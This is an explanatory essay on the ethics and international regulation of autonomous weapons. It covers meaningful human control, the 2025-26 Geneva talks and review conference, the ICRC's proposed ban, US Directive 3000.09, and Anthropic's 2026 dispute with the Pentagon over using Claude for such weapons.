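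Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested the effect of performance more directly in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), an experiment with a large sample of Americans. Support for autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether people believed these weapons made more or fewer errors than weapons under human control. The experiment found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition. Better performance therefore seems to reduce the aversion, though the experiments do not show that it would eliminate it. This is a problem for Sparrow's argument, because a custom that weakens as the machines improve is a poor basis for a permanent ban.

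Aversion to machine decisions can also be a mistake, since preferring a doctor to a more accurate formula does not make the doctor right more often. Opinion surveys can show what people find disrespectful, but not how many additional deaths are worth accepting to avoid that disrespect.

### Why surgery is different

A patient who agrees to surgery by a robot accepts a risk for their own sake. If the robot makes fewer mistakes than a surgeon, the hospital can offer that as a reason to choose it. An army can't offer the same reason to an enemy soldier, because a more accurate weapon only makes his death more likely. The civilians around him and soldiers who are trying to surrender benefit instead. Fewer mistakes can justify the choice of weapon to them, but killing the target needs a separate justification, such as the danger he poses to others.

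Benefit seems to matter at least as much as consent, since people accept defibrillators that shock unconscious patients. Withdrawing life support is closer to killing, but the people deciding try to follow the patient's wishes, whereas armies do not consider the wishes of their targets.

Some writers have argued that civilians in a war zone consent in a sense. People in Pakistan's tribal areas reportedly preferred American drone strikes to the Pakistani army's far more destructive operations, and civilians elsewhere might also prefer accurate robots to frightened young soldiers. Sparrow replies that such consent is coerced. An army that offers civilians a choice between two ways of fighting around their homes creates both dangers, whereas a surgeon who offers a patient two operations did not cause the disease. The civilians' preference is still a good reason to use the safer weapon in an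 attack that is justified on other grounds.

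## The Geneva talks on human control of weapons

States have spent more than a decade in Geneva trying to agree on how much of the decision to kill they may leave to a machine. In September 2026 their experts adopted a text that requires "control and human judgment" over autonomous weapons. In November the states again put off deciding whether to make any such rule binding.

### Where meaningful human control came from

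The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always remain under human control, and the group asked what would count as control. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on, with no other information, has only trivial control over the weapon. Article 36 later argued that meaningful control also requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information, the chance to intervene in time, and people who are accountable for the result.

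For a commander, the idea comes down to four requirements.

1. The commander knows what kinds of target the weapon will attack and what else is in the area.
2. The weapon operates only for as long, and only over as wide an area, as that knowledge holds good.
3. Someone can stop the weapon in time.
4. A person with real power over these choices answers for the attack.

Limits on time and area can matter more than better software. Suppose a weapon that targets military trucks wrongly attacks one in every 10,000 civilian vehicles it detects, and 50 civilian vehicles an hour use the road it monitors. A two-hour mission would cause 0.01 wrongful attacks on average, and a 30-day patrol would cause 3.6. Software with a tenth of the error rate would reduce the patrol's average to 0.36, which is still 36 times the figure for the short mission. A commander also knows much less about who will be on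 that road in a month than about who is there now.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven generalised the idea in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. A weapon that keeps firing at soldiers after they surrender fails this condition. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both its capabilities and effects and that others may rightly hold them responsible.

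Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An implanted defibrillator can meet both while nobody is watching, but it stops tracking the relevant reasons if the patient refuses resuscitation and the doctor leaves the shocks on. An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds is in the loop, yet may know too little to meet the tracing condition. The difficulty is that someone still has to decide which reasons should count as relevant, since a weapon could respond perfectly to the reasons of a commander who wants a massacre.

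### Control of surgical robots

Fanny Ficuciello, Guglielmo Tamburrini and colleagues applied the idea to operating theatres in *Autonomy in Surgical Robots and Its Meaningful Human Control* (2019). They proposed that how the surgeon controls the robot should depend on its level of autonomy. When a robot only steadies or restricts the surgeon's movements, the surgeon controls it directly. When it carries out a task such as stitching, the surgeon supervises and can take over. When it proposes plans, the surgeon also has to choose or approve one.

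They also distinguished between bone and soft tissue. Bone keeps its shape, so a plan made from a scan usually still fits when the robot starts cutting. Soft tissue moves and deforms, so the surgeon may need to supervise more closely even if the robot's formal level of autonomy is the same. The live-rabbit experiment in Seoul came close to this kind of supervision, since the surgeon handed over control for well under a minute at a time.

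The idea suits surgery because one person can often meet all four requirements. The surgeon has examined the patient, works in a small area for a few hours, can stop the robot, and is accountable for the operation. In an army, one officer may write the target criteria, another may launch the weapon, and a third may be the only one who can recall it.

### The dispute over "human judgement and control"

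The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties agreed in 2016 to set up a group of government experts on autonomous weapons. In Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, a former member of the American delegation explains that the group works by consensus, so any state can block wording it opposes. Most states wanted to require "meaningful human control" at all times. The United States and others objected that the meaning of the phrase varies by state and context.

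From 2024 the group therefore drafted parts of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The central sentence of the 18 December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), began "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed". The draft turned this into measures that resemble the four requirements, and delegates argued over several of these measures in the last week of talks. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records much of the argument.

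| Requirement | Draft of December 2025 | Dispute in the last week |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of target and setting | Users can adequately anticipate the weapon's effects, and a person assesses the legal obligations | Canada was open to covering only effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate |
| Limits on time and area | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The Red Cross wanted the number of engagements put back after a revision dropped it |
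| Ability to intervene | People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it deactivates or destroys itself | Singapore thought nobody could intervene while an air defence system was responding to a threat seconds away |
| A responsible person | A responsible chain of command, with no transfer of responsibility to machines | Bangladesh feared that human involvement would become remote or merely procedural |

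Delegates also argued about the order of the words "human", "judgement" and "control". Israel thought that "human judgement and control" might suggest that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. It preferred "control and human judgment", since people can exercise judgement when they design a system, plan a mission or activate a weapon. Britain agreed, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a military needs. Portugal insisted that control must be human. Campaigners also wanted "human" to apply to both judgement and control, as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) sets out.

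The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This answers Singapore's objection fairly well, because even if an air defence crew cannot approve every shot, it can choose when to turn on automatic fire and what the system may shoot at.

The ICRC and Egypt also regarded the listed measures as a minimum and thought states must apply all of them. Canada thought the choice of measures depended on the circumstances and that states need not apply them all. If Canada is right, a state could keep the power to switch a weapon off without setting a firm limit on where it searches for targets.

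### The report of 4 September 2026

On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, he explains that he removed a paragraph because states could not agree whether to write "shall" or "should". Austria regretted the removal because the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things. In the December draft, states were to refrain from making, buying or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

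The group stopped the clock on the evening of Friday 4 September and finished in the early hours of Saturday. Its report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, and lists ways to exercise them, along with measures on risk and accountability. The quoted words are the chair's, from his presentation of the text a week later in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

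Russia and the United States insisted on late changes that weakened the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version leaves out references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch also objects that the text covers only international humanitarian law. The UN General Assembly's December resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), had affirmed that human rights law applies to these weapons too.

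Predictability and reliability had been part of meaningful human control since Article 36 explained the idea, because a commander cannot control the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably. Some of that idea remains in the text, since the chair described the measures on risk as resting on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances. But the text now does less to stop a government from fielding a poorly tested weapon.

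States also disagree about what they accepted. Türkiye said on the last day that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia argued the following week that each state should choose its own forms of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but still wanted to use the text as the basis for a treaty.

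The experts made progress on which weapons the text covers. The chair recorded that coverage depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed to do. He also distinguished between a particular formation that soldiers have selected and a category of targets from which the machine selects. A weapon sent to find "any armed man" in a town is still autonomous, even though a person wrote the description. This weakens the argument that a commander who defines the category has already chosen the targets.

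Targeting software like Lavender falls outside the text as long as a person approves each strike, however briefly. A state could therefore avoid the rules on autonomous weapons by adding a careless approval step, although the general law of targeting would still apply. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the software that selects targets and strike times as a weapon system in its own right.

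### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding treaty, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. In October, 163 states backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) explained that campaigners wanted it to set a one-year deadline for a treaty.

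Nearly 100 states wanted binding commitments, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russian objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of several meetings, and the final negotiations ran past 4 a.m. on Saturday.

The conference gave the experts two more years. Anews reports that in 2027 and 2028 they will develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the convention. Anews also reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

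The new mandate is firmer than the old one because the experts must now produce an instrument, not just elements of one. But the same states can still block a treaty in 2028. Supporters could instead negotiate through the General Assembly or in a separate process without a consensus rule, as campaigners did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. The former American delegate warns that such a process could leave states bound by different rules and make it harder for allies to fight together. A treaty without the main military powers would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons, though it might make their use less acceptable.

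### A ban on targeting people or "appropriate" judgement

The ICRC wants much firmer rules than the experts adopted. In a working paper for the September session, it proposes banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly (ICRC, 2026). Other autonomous weapons could attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would exclude a house that fighters are using, which may be a lawful target but can become an ordinary home again before the weapon arrives.

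US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

| | ICRC proposal | Directive 3000.09, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that target people | A ban | No ban, but senior officials usually have to review the weapon first |
| Other targets | Only objects that are military by nature | Any lawful target |
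| Human part | Minimum limits on each use, and the ability to deactivate the weapon | "Appropriate" judgement, with realistic testing and training |
| Legal force | A binding treaty | Internal policy that the department can change |

In a paper for the 2018 talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement differs between weapons and settings. It added that people can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. That is sensible for air defence, but the word "appropriate" excludes very little. An officer who sends a weapon to hunt riflemen over a town for a month could call the judgement made at launch appropriate, and nothing in the term shows why that is wrong.

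The ICRC's ban is easier to apply. It would have protected the girl who scouted for the Taliban in Paul Scharre's account from any autonomous weapon, whatever its orders. It would also prohibit some weapons that pose little danger to civilians, such as an automatic gun covering a fenced strip that no civilian can enter. The ban also fits the argument from dignity imperfectly, because an autonomous weapon could still kill a tank's crew without anyone having chosen them. The better reason for distinguishing people from tanks is that a tank is almost always a military target, while a person may be a civilian, wounded or trying to surrender.

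The Congressional Research Service (2026) traces the directive to November 2012, and as of March the latest version was from January 2023. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Draft defence bills in Congress would require designs that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, a phrase as flexible as the directive's wording.

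Other American guidance points towards less human input. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine, approved in April, that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This reply describes current practice, so it does not contradict a doctrine about future systems.

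### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract dispute raised the same question in early 2026. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's language model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. The company insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department said that it did not intend to use the model for either, but that a supplier could not dictate how the military operates.

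Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement on 26 February that the leading AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that proper safeguards did not exist. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement kept people responsible for the use of force. The Pentagon was still using Claude when the war with Iran began a day later. Anthropic challenged the supply chain label in court.

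The Pentagon had a fair point about authority, because an elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters for its wars. But a supplier may know better than its customer how often a product fails, and can reasonably refuse to sell it for a use the supplier considers unsafe. Such a refusal is weak protection for the public, because the government can buy from someone else. The June memorandum also strengthens the government's position. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

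### Which objections reliability would answer

Most of Anthropic's stated case would no longer apply if models became reliable enough. Enough reliability would also remove the fear that a weapon will mistake a bus for a troop carrier, provided engineers have tested it in conditions like those where the army uses it. Better predictability would also help commanders foresee a weapon's effects and therefore answer for them.

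Making the weapon more reliable would not solve the problems of human supervision, and could worsen the automation bias seen in the Patriot crews. A rule that depends on a person noticing rare mistakes therefore requires training the supervisors and regularly testing both them and the weapon.

Even a flawless weapon could carry out a bad order, and the objections based on mercy and human dignity would still apply to it. Anyone who objects only to errors should be able to say what error rate would be low enough, and should accept a weapon that meets it. A ban based on dignity does not depend on the error rate. The ICRC has proposed both kinds of rule. Its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would stop applying to a design that became predictable, while its proposed ban on targeting people would apply however accurate the weapon was.

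The second kind of rule will be harder to obtain by 2028. The experts have dropped ethical considerations from their text, and their new mandate centres on humanitarian law, which already allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters. Supporters of a ban on targeting people will probably have to argue mainly that machines cannot reliably tell who is a fighter, an argument that weakens as the machines improve.
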